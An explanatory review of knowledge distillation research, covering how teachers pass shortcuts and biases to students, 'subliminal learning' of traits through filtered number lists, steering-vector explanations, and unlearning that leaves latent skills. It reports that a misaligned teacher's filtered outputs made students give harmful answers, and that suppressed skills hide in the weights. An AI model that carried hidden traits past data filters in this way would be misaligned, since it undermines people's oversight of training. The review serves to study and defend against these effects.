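Other experiments, which gave students the same data but different teachers, do show inheritance. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to rely less on colour. They then distilled it into a smaller ResNet-18, using pictures with unaltered colours. When they changed the colours of test pictures, the teacher gave the same answer as before 92.5% of the time and the student 82.1%. The figure was 71.3% for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher and 74.0% for one distilled from an ordinary ResNet-50. Most of the improvement therefore came from this particular teacher rather than from distillation in general.

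A preference for shape over texture also passed from teacher to student. Ojha and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and measured the share of correct answers that matched the shape. This share was 0.81 for a teacher trained on pictures in the styles of various paintings and 0.21 for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher. Distillation on ordinary pictures raised the ResNet-18's share to 0.26 when the teacher's outputs counted for little in the loss and to 0.50 when they counted for a lot. But in the second case, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.

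Harmful biases can spread the same way. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 teacher to classify faces by gender, using 4,000 faces from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. The teacher was fairly accurate overall but did relatively poorly on the seventh group. The student, another ResNet-20, was trained on 3,850 faces, including 2,000 from that group. Without a teacher, it did about equally well on all seven groups. Distillation made it more accurate overall but helped less with the seventh group, so its accuracy on that group fell behind the others. The student inherited a bias, but not clearly a shortcut, because the teacher may simply have been bad at classifying faces from a group it had never seen.

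Whether a student picks up its teacher's preferences seems to depend on how similar the two networks are. When a vision transformer with a shape preference of 0.62 was distilled into a convolutional network, the student's shape preference was 0.20, compared with 0.21 without distillation.

### When do the outputs reveal a shortcut?

Wu and colleagues found that students follow their own data, while Ojha and colleagues found that they take after their teachers. A linear model shows how both can be true. Take the classifier from the earlier Waterbirds example,

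score = 2 · bird + 3 · background

where both features are again +1 or −1. If the student's data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the teacher's scores are always 5 and −5. Any pair of weights that adds up to 5 reproduces them. The student could use only the bird (5 and 0), only the background (0 and 5), or any mixture.

If we add one waterbird on land, which the teacher scores as −1, the student's bird weight minus its background weight must equal −1. The two weights must still add up to 5, so they can only be 2 for the bird and 3 for the background, the same as the teacher's. Training on the label "waterbird" would have discouraged the shortcut, but training on the teacher's score makes the student copy it exactly. If the teacher had used only the bird, the same picture would have taught the student to ignore the background too.

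Ojha and colleagues make this argument more generally. With m inputs and a bias term, a linear teacher's scores on m + 1 suitable examples determine it completely, while labels show only which side of the boundary each example is on. Real networks have far too many weights for this to hold exactly, but the linear case explains why a few pictures that contradict the shortcut can matter so much. The teacher's scores on those pictures reveal what it relies on, which helps the student if the teacher is sound and harms the student if the teacher is biased.

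Results on social bias are also mixed. *What's Left After Distillation?* (2024) reports that distilled students were fairer across demographic groups than students trained without a teacher, and that higher temperatures made them fairer still, up to a point. It also found that distillation affected accuracy on particular classes even when overall accuracy barely changed.

In *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in language models. They trained students the way DistilBERT was trained and measured how strongly the students associated men and women with stereotyped words, such as those for careers and families, with zero meaning no association. With all three parts of the DistilBERT loss, the average score over six tests was 0.99. Without the part that matches BERT's output probabilities, it was about 0.70,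 though general language ability also fell slightly. But the association became stronger in two of the six tests, and a drop from 1.43 to 0.14 in one test accounts for most of the change in the average. Debiasing the teacher first, while keeping output matching, lowered the average from 0.99 to 0.84. Ahn and colleagues did not vary the starting weights, so their results can't show what copying BERT's layers contributed.

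### Do copied layers make a student more robust?

Cheng and colleagues ran the largest comparison of shortcuts in teachers and distilled students, and the only one here that also tried copying weights. They used Waterbirds, CelebA's blond-hair task, MultiNLI, and QQP, a set of paired questions that may or may not mean the same thing. In the two text tasks, MultiNLI and QQP, networks tend to rely on how many words the paired texts share, so the out-of-distribution tests use pairs for which word overlap is misleading.

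The networks came from four families, BERT and T5 for text and ResNet and ViT for images, each in five sizes. Cheng and colleagues trained them both in the ordinary way and with eight debiasing methods, five for text and three for images. Some of these methods first train a deliberately biased network and use its predictions to correct the main one, while others change how often each example appears or retrain the last layer. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

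On average, students scored 5.1 points lower than their larger teachers on in-distribution data and 7.3 points lower on out-of-distribution data. Students close to their teacher in size lost less. A larger teacher was not always better. For the smallest students of ordinarily trained teachers, moving from the third-largest to the second-largest teacher raised the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. These comparisons don't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of model capacity.

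Comparing distilled students with students of the same size trained without a teacher is more informative. Distillation changed in-distribution accuracy by 1.4 points, out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.7 points and the spurious gap by 2.2 points. These changes are consistent with distilled students doing better on in-distribution data and slightly worse on out-of-distribution data, which matches most of the detailed results for images. If so, about two thirds of the wider gap came from better performance on ordinary examples rather than more failures on difficult ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that distillation may make a student rely more on spurious features, but the averages give only modest support for this.

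They then tried three remedies. One was to copy the teacher's first few layers into the student, or all of its weights if the two were the same size. Another was stepwise distillation, in which each network teaches one slightly smaller than itself. The last was better training data, either filtered text or images with groups of equal size. The table shows how far the students fell short of their teachers, in percentage points. The last column is recalculated from the first two:

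| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Difference in spurious gap, as published | Difference in spurious gap, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Teacher's weights copied | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| Stepwise distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |

The published differences in spurious gap can't be right if all the columns average the same experiments. If a teacher scores 90% on in-distribution data and 80% on out-of-distribution data, its gap is 10 points. A student that falls short by 5.1 and 7.3 points scores 84.9% and 72.7%, a gap of 12.2 points. The two gaps differ by 2.2 points, not the published 12.7. The published figures are close to the sum of the two shortfalls instead of their difference. Averaging absolute differences would not explain this, because the result could be at most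 about 12.4.

With the recalculated figures, the benefit of copying weights shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.4. The out-of-distribution column is a better guide for comparing the remedies. On those examples, better data brought students 1.9 points closer to their teachers, against 1.4 for stepwise distillation and 0.8 for copying. In the recalculated figures, copying ranks first and better data last, but better data ranks last only because it improved in-distribution accuracy even more. The data remedy also changed how the teachers were trained, which makes its figures harder to compare with the others.

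Even the 0.8-point gain may not be a real effect, since Cheng and colleagues call the gains from copying non-significant. Out of distribution, distilled students differed from students without a teacher by 0.7 points, whether or not they copied the teacher's weights. The students without copied weights were probably pretrained too, which would make any benefit of copying harder to see.

Cheng and colleagues also do not explain whether they cut the teacher's layers down to fit the student, as weight selection does, or copied only between networks with matching layers. The BERT, T5 and ViT networks have a different width at each size, so a teacher's layers don't fit into a smaller student unchanged. The three smallest ViT networks all have 12 layers, so copying the "first few" layers would not by itself make one fit into another.

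Finally, most of the teachers had been debiased, and a biased teacher's shortcut might carry over more or less easily than their robustness.

### Why copying can preserve both robustness and shortcuts

In the linear example, the biased teacher has weights of 2 for the bird and 3 for the background, while a sound teacher has weights of 5 and 0. When birds and backgrounds always agree, the two teachers give identical outputs, so copying weights can pass on the difference between them but distillation alone cannot.

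On these pictures, every step of gradient descent changes both of the student's weights by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays what it was at the start, while training brings their sum to 5:

| Starting weights | Bird, background at the start | Bird, background after training | Score for a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| Sound teacher's | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5 |
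| Sound teacher's, halved | 2.5, 0 | 3.75, 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Biased teacher's | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | −1 |

The training data and the teacher's outputs are the same in all four cases, but only the students that start from the sound teacher's weights recognise the waterbird on land. Training preserves the preference in the starting weights because nothing in the data conflicts with it. If the student is also trained on birds against the wrong background, matching the teacher's outputs determines both weights, so the starting point no longer matters.

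That last step assumes that training can make the student match its teacher, but in deep networks it often fails to. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet-20 into a randomly initialised network of the same size and design, so the student could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly. After 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, the student gave the same top answer as the teacher on only 79% of its training images, and after 5,000 epochs on 83%.

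They then started the student partway between random weights and the trained teacher's:

θ_start = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or below, the trained student still often disagreed with the teacher. At 0.375 and above, agreement was nearly 100%. Plots of the loss suggest that the student reaches the same valley as its teacher only if it starts close enough, and otherwise ends up in a different valley with a higher loss. Unlike in the linear example, the starting weights matter here even though the teacher's outputs are available for every picture, and their effect appears abruptly instead of growing in proportion to λ.

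If the teacher in such an experiment relied on a shortcut, a student in the same valley would probably rely on it too. Stanton and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test smaller students, for which the result may not hold. A ViT-T initialized by weight selection starts very close to its teacher in one sense, because all its weights come from the teacher. But cutting the network has changed what it computes, and there may be no setting of the smaller network's weights that reproduces the teacher exactly.

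### Agreement with the teacher is not robustness

Two networks can agree on most pictures while using different cues. On the Waterbirds training set, a teacher that classifies by the background alone and a student that classifies by the bird alone would agree on 95% of pictures. They would disagree on the rest, where the background shortcut gives the wrong answer, so those are the pictures to compare them on.

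Part of the agreement between student and teacher is also unrelated to distillation. Stanton and colleagues trained control students to match a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did, because accurate networks tend to agree wherever they are right. When student and teacher were both ResNet-56 networks, more distillation data increased their agreement but reduced the student's accuracy, since the student had been more accurate than its teacher.

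Other studies differ on how closely agreement is related to accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, on small data sets, agreement rose with the benefit of distillation, again for students as large as their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between agreement and performance in language models.

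A student may benefit from representing its inputs differently from its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied strong students that learn from the outputs of weaker teachers, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In their mathematical model, the student improves on its teacher if it has enough data and both learn from data with the same share of minority-group examples, which contradict the shortcut. The improvement is larger when the two networks represent the groups differently, because the student can't reproduce all of the teacher's errors. Copying the teacher's weights would tend to make the representations more alike, so it might reduce the student's chance of correcting a biased teacher, though Liu and colleagues did not test copying.

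In their model, a student can do worse with balanced data than with the teacher's original mixture of groups. If only 10% of the teacher's examples came from the minority group, and the two networks represent the groups very differently, the best data for the student also have about 10% minority examples. The teacher's group-related errors roughly cancel out over the mixture it was trained on. With a different mixture, some of the error remains and the student learns it. This applies to students that learn only from the teacher's outputs, since correct labels would oppose those errors.

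Starting from the teacher's *untrained* weights had no such effect on agreement. Stanton and colleagues gave some students the same random initial weights as their ResNet-20 teacher. On test pictures, these students agreed with the teacher 77.1% of the time, against 77.2% for students with other random weights, and their accuracy was no different. Only their internal activations were slightly more similar to the teacher's. Cheng and colleagues cite this result to explain why copying trained layers helped so little, but Stanton and colleagues had copied untrained weights.

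## Why can a shared starting point pass on traits that the training data do not show?

A network's outputs all depend on the same weights, so training that gives it a new trait also slightly changes its outputs on unrelated inputs. A student that imitates those outputs can acquire the trait, especially if it started from the same weights as its teacher. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The starting weights matter far more here than when the student learns from the teacher's outputs on the task itself, where Stanton and colleagues found that giving a student its teacher's untrained weights made no difference.

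In most experiments on subliminal learning, the student is the same size as its teacher and starts from the weights the teacher had before acquiring the trait. Those weights don't contain the trait, so the student has to get it from the teacher's outputs.

### Owls and numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated the effect in language models, in work that *Nature* published in April 2026. Their main experiment has four steps:

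1. Instruct a language model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384, and discard any reply that refers to the trait.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction.
4. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the published version, reports that a student of a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Code and written-out reasoning about mathematics problems also carried traits. Number lists from a misaligned teacher made its students produce harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

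The filter might have missed some hint of the trait. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and had other language models search the data, but neither method reliably found one. Changing the student gave stronger evidence against a missed hint. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. An ordinary hint about owls should have affected both. Some traits, such as wealth-seeking behaviour, did not transfer.

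### Learning digits from noise

Subliminal learning also occurs in small image classifiers. Cloud and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra with no meaning. The teacher learns from labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its three extra outputs change anyway because they draw on the same hidden layers.

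The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match only the three extra outputs, on pictures of random noise. It never receives a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. The students still classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, against about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Hinton and colleagues' student had never seen a 3 either, but it did receive the teacher's probabilities for that digit.

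Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, varied the starting weights and the parts of the network that training could change:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different random starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same start, only the extra outputs' own weights trained | 8.4% |
| Same start, only the shared hidden layers trained | 73.1% |

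The learning happens in the shared hidden layers. The student's ten digit outputs keep their random starting weights, because training to match the extra outputs does not change them. The student can therefore recognise digits only if its hidden layers learn to produce features that suit those weights. The teacher's hidden layers adapted to the same random weights, which probably explains why a student with different ones gains nothing.

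Li and colleagues also found that noise worked better than real digit pictures. They argue that noise activates more of the network's features, so matching outputs on it reveals more of what changed in the teacher. They saw a similar pattern in a language model with 7 billion weights whose teacher had a preference for cats. Students named cats as their favourite in 91% of answers after training on number lists, 63% after training on replies to gibberish, and 34% after training on replies to medical questions.

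### Why imitation moves the student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student and teacher started from the same weights, one sufficiently small imitation step on any inputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. The core of the argument is short if the loss is half the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, which is simpler than the usual distillation loss.

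Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is small. Let J be the grid of numbers that records how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, for one input and at θ₀. Then

teacher's output ≈ student's output + JΔ

The student's error is therefore −JΔ. Gradient descent multiplies this error by Jᵀ, which is J with its rows and columns exchanged, and moves the weights the opposite way. With a step size of η, the student's weights change by

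step = η · JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ, found by multiplying matching entries and adding them up, shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · step = η · ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's new weights make no difference, in this approximation, to its outputs on the chosen input. Otherwise, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

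The same inequality applies to the trait. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small step that reduced its loss on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". Δ points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, so any small step with a positive inner product with Δ also lowers it. The student therefore becomes more likely to finish the sentence with "owl", even if its own training step used only numbers.

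A network with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why the starting point matters. The only training input is (1, 1), where the output is w₁ + w₂. The teacher has moved from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it outputs 2, while a student at (0, 0) outputs 0. Here J is (1, 1) and JᵀJΔ is (2, 2), so one step of size 0.5 takes the student to (1, 1), which are exactly the teacher's weights.

A student that starts at (2, 0) already matches the teacher's output of 2 on the training input, so its error is zero and its weights never change. It does not gain the teacher's second weight, so on the input (0, 1) it outputs 0, while the teacher and the first student output 1. Matching the teacher on the training input therefore does not ensure that a student computes its answer the same way.

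The first student's perfect match depends on the choice of teacher. If the teacher had moved to (1, 0), the student would have stopped at (0.5, 0.5), making half of the teacher's change in the first weight and also changing the second, which the teacher had not changed. If the teacher had moved to (1, −1), its output on (1, 1) would still have been 0, and the student would not have moved.

The theorem sets no minimum on how much of a trait transfers. It assumes that the teacher and student each take one small training step, and that the student learns from the teacher's exact outputs instead of filtered samples. In a discussion of the work, Cloud and colleagues conceded that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone.

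Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts through ordinary training. At 78% of the steps in the digit experiment, imitating the extra outputs also moved the student slightly towards recognising digits. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, roughly the rate expected from guessing, although the student still matched the extra outputs about as well.

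Weak effects seem to accumulate in language models too. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026; a different team from Liu, Dong and Lei) scored each number list by how much more probable the trait instruction made it. The score barely predicted the effect of one training step on that list, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Across ten students trained on lists with different average scores, however, those averages correlated with the change after 200 steps at 0.77 to 0.85.

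### Is a shared start necessary?

Models can pass on these traits without sharing starting weights, but shared weights make a large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. Some versions share their random initialisation, some share the order of their pretraining text, and others share neither.

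In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal, then had it generate lists of numbers. They trained a student on 10,000 of these lists and measured the probability it gave to that animal when completing new sentences. Control students were trained on lists from a model without the added preference.

A run beats every control if its student gives the animal a higher probability than any control student does for the same pair of models and the same animal. The gain is the student's probability minus that of the control trained with the same settings, in percentage points:

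| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
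| Same initialisation, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialisation, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Different designs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians cover only successful runs, meaning those that beat every control. When both initialisation and data order differed, for example, 19% of runs succeeded, and their median gain was 0.8 points. In every row with a share below 50%, the typical run did not succeed. The successes are still far too common to be chance. With both initialisation and data order different, 5,010 runs succeeded, and random variation alone would produce more than 586 successes only 5% of the time.

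The Pythia rows also contain different mixtures of animals. For dogs alone, the four medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6 points. Averages over all runs, successful or not, give a fairer comparison. For dogs, students of the same model gained on average 38 points more than students that shared only the initialisation, which in turn gained 7 points more than students that shared neither initialisation nor data order.

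In the theorem, "shared initialisation" means that teacher and student begin to diverge from the same weights. For a fine-tuned language model, those are the *pretrained* weights, and only the same-model rows meet this condition. The term can also refer to the random weights before pretraining, which the models in the second row shared. Those models had moved apart over 143,000 training steps before the teacher acquired its preference. Sharing random weights still helped in Pythia, but Tang and colleagues detected no such benefit in OLMo.

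Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M differ in depth and width, so they cannot share initial weights. Transfer still occurred in both directions. With the same data order and the larger model as teacher, 31% of runs beat every control, and those runs had a median gain of 3.6 points. With the smaller model as teacher, 18% did, with a median gain of 0.9 points. When the data order differed, the larger teacher succeeded less often than the smaller one (11% of runs versus 20%).

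Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which is closer to ordinary distillation. The students wrote the text themselves, and the researchers screened it for mentions of the animal. Preferences again transferred between different models, but this time students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage.

In this version, however, the trait is partly visible, because a teacher that favours bears can raise the probability of "bear" in text that never mentions one. The researchers tested this with a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they excluded 43 animal names, transfer fell sharply between copies of the same model and almost vanished from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Shared weights may therefore matter most for the transfer that remains without the animal names,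 though some of the remaining tokens could also be related to the animal.

A larger teacher does not always affect a small student, even with this richer signal. The bear preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In the four failures, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion weights. The preference transferred much more readily from Pythia-160M to larger models than in the other direction.

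Swapping the teacher and student often changed the amount of transfer, even between models of the same size. Pretraining also affected the two roles differently. In one number experiment, a model taken partway through pretraining was a fairly effective teacher but a poor student. Weak transfer between two copies of one model therefore doesn't rule out stronger transfer to a different model.

### What carries the trait?

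The simplest way the lists could carry a trait is through how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that kept the teacher's frequencies but had no connection to the prompt or to one another. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier work on larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers must also matter in some models.

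More evidence comes from divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would choose the same number at most positions and different numbers at a few. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues removed most of the transfer by leaving these rare tokens out of the training loss.

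An earlier proposal was that particular numbers are entangled with particular words, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". But transfer persisted when Schrodi's team excluded entangled tokens from training, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Entanglement may contribute, but it can't be the whole mechanism.

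Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how learning a few numbers produces a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues propose that the link is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the residual stream. They calculate it as the difference between the stream's average with the trait instruction and its average without it.

To test the teacher's role, the researchers removed the instruction and added the vector directly while the teacher generated number lists. Students trained on these lists still acquired the trait. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the vector, almost none of the trait transferred.

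Training shifted the student's residual stream in a direction closely aligned with the teacher's vector. Undoing the shift in that direction removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour, and adding the shift to the original model made it express the trait without training.

This account explains how a student can learn a preference from numbers. The vector makes the model more likely to mention owls in answers about animals, but it also accidentally affects which numbers the model chooses. Filtering removes any mention of owls and leaves these accidental effects. If the student learns the vector from them, it acquires the preference for owls too. In a different model, the same preference corresponds to a different vector with different accidental effects, so a student that starts from that model can learn much less about the preference from the numbers.

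The vector also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5, students generally acquired a preference for the animals that the vector could make the original model favour, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor subliminal training had an effect.

Other experiments support parts of this explanation:

- Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that an emerald-loving teacher could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of their tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Across 12 settings, the effect of adding the teacher's vector correlated with this pattern at 0.35 to 0.81, while two measures based on entangled tokens did much worse.
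- Amjith and colleagues trained a model that handles both text and images on number lists. Its internal representations of unrelated images shifted towards the trait, and adding a constant vector to the original model produced an even larger shift. Students of a cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved almost as often as students of a cat-loving one (39% against 42%, compared with 8% for the original model). The students seem to have acquired the topic more than the attitude.
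- *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds random noise to a model's weights and then uses the noisy model as the starting point for both teacher and student. Transfer became stronger, which suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal.

The steering-vector account is incomplete. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that removing the vector from a student does not remove the whole effect. In their language-model experiments, transfer occurred only with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves, and only with optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, such as Adam. They note that subliminal learning in small networks like the digit classifier requires neither.

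*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning in language models to LoRA. But Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer in Pythia-160M by training all the weights with plain gradient descent. Neither LoRA nor Adam is therefore essential, though they may make subliminal learning easier.

### Would it work for a student cut out of its teacher?

None of these studies tests a student made from part of its teacher's weights, whether by weight selection, pruning or removing layers. The closest case is the transfer from Pythia-410M to Pythia-160M, but that student received none of the teacher's weights. The studies also do not measure reliance on shortcuts. But if training on noise can pass on the ability to recognise digits, it could plausibly pass on a shortcut such as relying on image backgrounds too.

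The theorem does not extend to a smaller student that keeps only some of the teacher's starting weights. Suppose a linear teacher with two weights moves from (0, 0) to (−1, 2), so its output on the input (1, 1) is 1. A full-size student trained to match that output moves to (0.5, 0.5). The inner product of its change with the teacher's is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which is positive, as the theorem requires. A student with only the first weight can match the output only by raising that weight to 1, whereas the teacher lowered it to −1. The remaining weight has to make up for the missing one, which can move it in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

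A student that has just been cut down also differs from its teacher on almost every input. Most of each imitation step would go toward repairing the damage from the cut, and only a small part would reflect the trait. That small part could still add up over a long training run, as the weak alignment did in the digit experiment.

If the steering-vector account is right, students made by removing whole layers should be more susceptible to picking up the teacher's traits than students made by narrowing the residual stream, although this is only an inference. Removing layers leaves the stream at full width, so the teacher's vector could still fit and have some of the same accidental effects. Narrowing the stream discards part of the vector and changes how later layers respond to the rest.

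A test would also need to separate what the student inherits in its starting weights from what it learns from the teacher's outputs. A student made with the Minitron recipe, for example, may get part of a trait each way. To isolate subliminal learning, researchers would have to prune the student from the base model before the teacher acquires the trait, then compare the distilled student with one that started from the same weights but was distilled from a teacher without the trait.

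## How can an inherited behaviour be removed?

Starting a student from random weights prevents it from inheriting a behaviour through copied weights. The student can still learn the behaviour from its teacher's outputs or its own training data, so each route needs its own remedy. The clearest evidence about removing a behaviour from the weights comes from attempts to remove skills from language models. Training easily changes these models' outputs, but the skill often stays in the weights and returns after a little more training.

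### Two students with the same outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared two students that differed only in their starting weights in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first trained two language models of 100 million weights each, one on English and Korean text and the other on English alone. The English-only model never learned Korean, so it represents perfect removal of the language.

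They then trained both students to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. All the networks had the same size and design. By the end, both students' outputs were almost identical to the English-only model's.

The difference showed in a relearning test, which trains a network briefly on examples of the missing skill and measures how fast the skill comes back. The student that started from the bilingual weights regained Korean quickly, while the randomly initialised student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from models of 300 million weights that could also add and subtract.

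A latent capability is an ability that a network does not show in its outputs but regains after a little further training. The first student had a latent capability for Korean.

### Why equal outputs can hide different contents

A network with two weights in a row shows how this happens. Its output is v · w · x, where w detects some feature of the input x and v passes the result on. If v is 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of w.

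Suppose network A has w = 2 and network B has w = 0.1, and both have v = 0. If we train both for one step on the input 1 with a target output of 1, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1, the correction to v is proportional to w. In network A, v rises to 0.2 and the output to 0.4. In network B, v rises to 0.01 and the output to 0.001. The two networks gave identical outputs before this step, but A's detector still worked and only had to be reconnected.

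Imitation training doesn't remove the detector. Once A's outputs match those of the network it imitates, the error is zero and training no longer corrects w.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a general version for classifiers. A network can match the outputs of one retrained without certain data on every example, and still represent those examples differently inside. They also tested methods that make a ResNet-18 forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Their ideal case was a set of ten networks retrained without that class. They then trained all the networks on five pictures of the missing class and counted the epochs until accuracy on it reached 90%:

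| Network | Runs that recovered the class | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD (weakens the weights most important for the class) | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D (changes the internal features) | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Two of the methods left something behind that made the class easier to relearn. POUR-D (third row of the table) did not prevent a fast recovery, even though it works on the features directly. The networks treated with Amnesiac never recovered the class in the time allowed, so fast recovery is common but not inevitable.

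Part of the explanation may be that training adds a suppressing mechanism instead of deleting anything. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress the unwanted knowledge during training. After one common removal method, accuracy measured from a language model's inner layers fell to about 20%, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests the information was still there, because reversing those answers would make about 80% of them correct.

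Such traces can last. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different training histories still had measurably different internal features after 50,000 further updates of the same training, although their accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points on average.

Traces of a removed behaviour may sit in the layers that a student is most likely to copy. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested speech models that had learned German and then lost it while learning another language. These models relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never encountered it, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers. Copying a teacher's first layers could plausibly carry a latent capability to the student, though the speech experiment did not copy layers into smaller models.

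### Suppress first, then distil

Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted skill, and if they had one, they could simply use it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the English-only model with a suppressed version of the bilingual one. They tried three ways of suppressing Korean:

- Gradient difference lowers the usual loss on English and raises it on Korean.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability when it reads Korean.
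- RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on Korean text and holds them steady on English text.

Suppression looks thorough and needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Maximum entropy raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, roughly that of a model guessing the next token at random, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. But the model quickly regained its Korean in the relearning test.

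Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialised student of the same design. These students kept the wanted skills and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the suppressed models did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model whose training data had never contained the unwanted skill.

The result depends on how well the first step, unlearning, works. In arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the model unlearned with maximum entropy. The RMU model's student also relearned multiplication and division faster than the other students.

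The team describes a clearer failure in a post also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled that model into a small student, which regained the ability easily. In another experiment with simple stories, they left the teacher unchanged and removed the unwanted examples from the distillation data, but the student still learned the unwanted skill.

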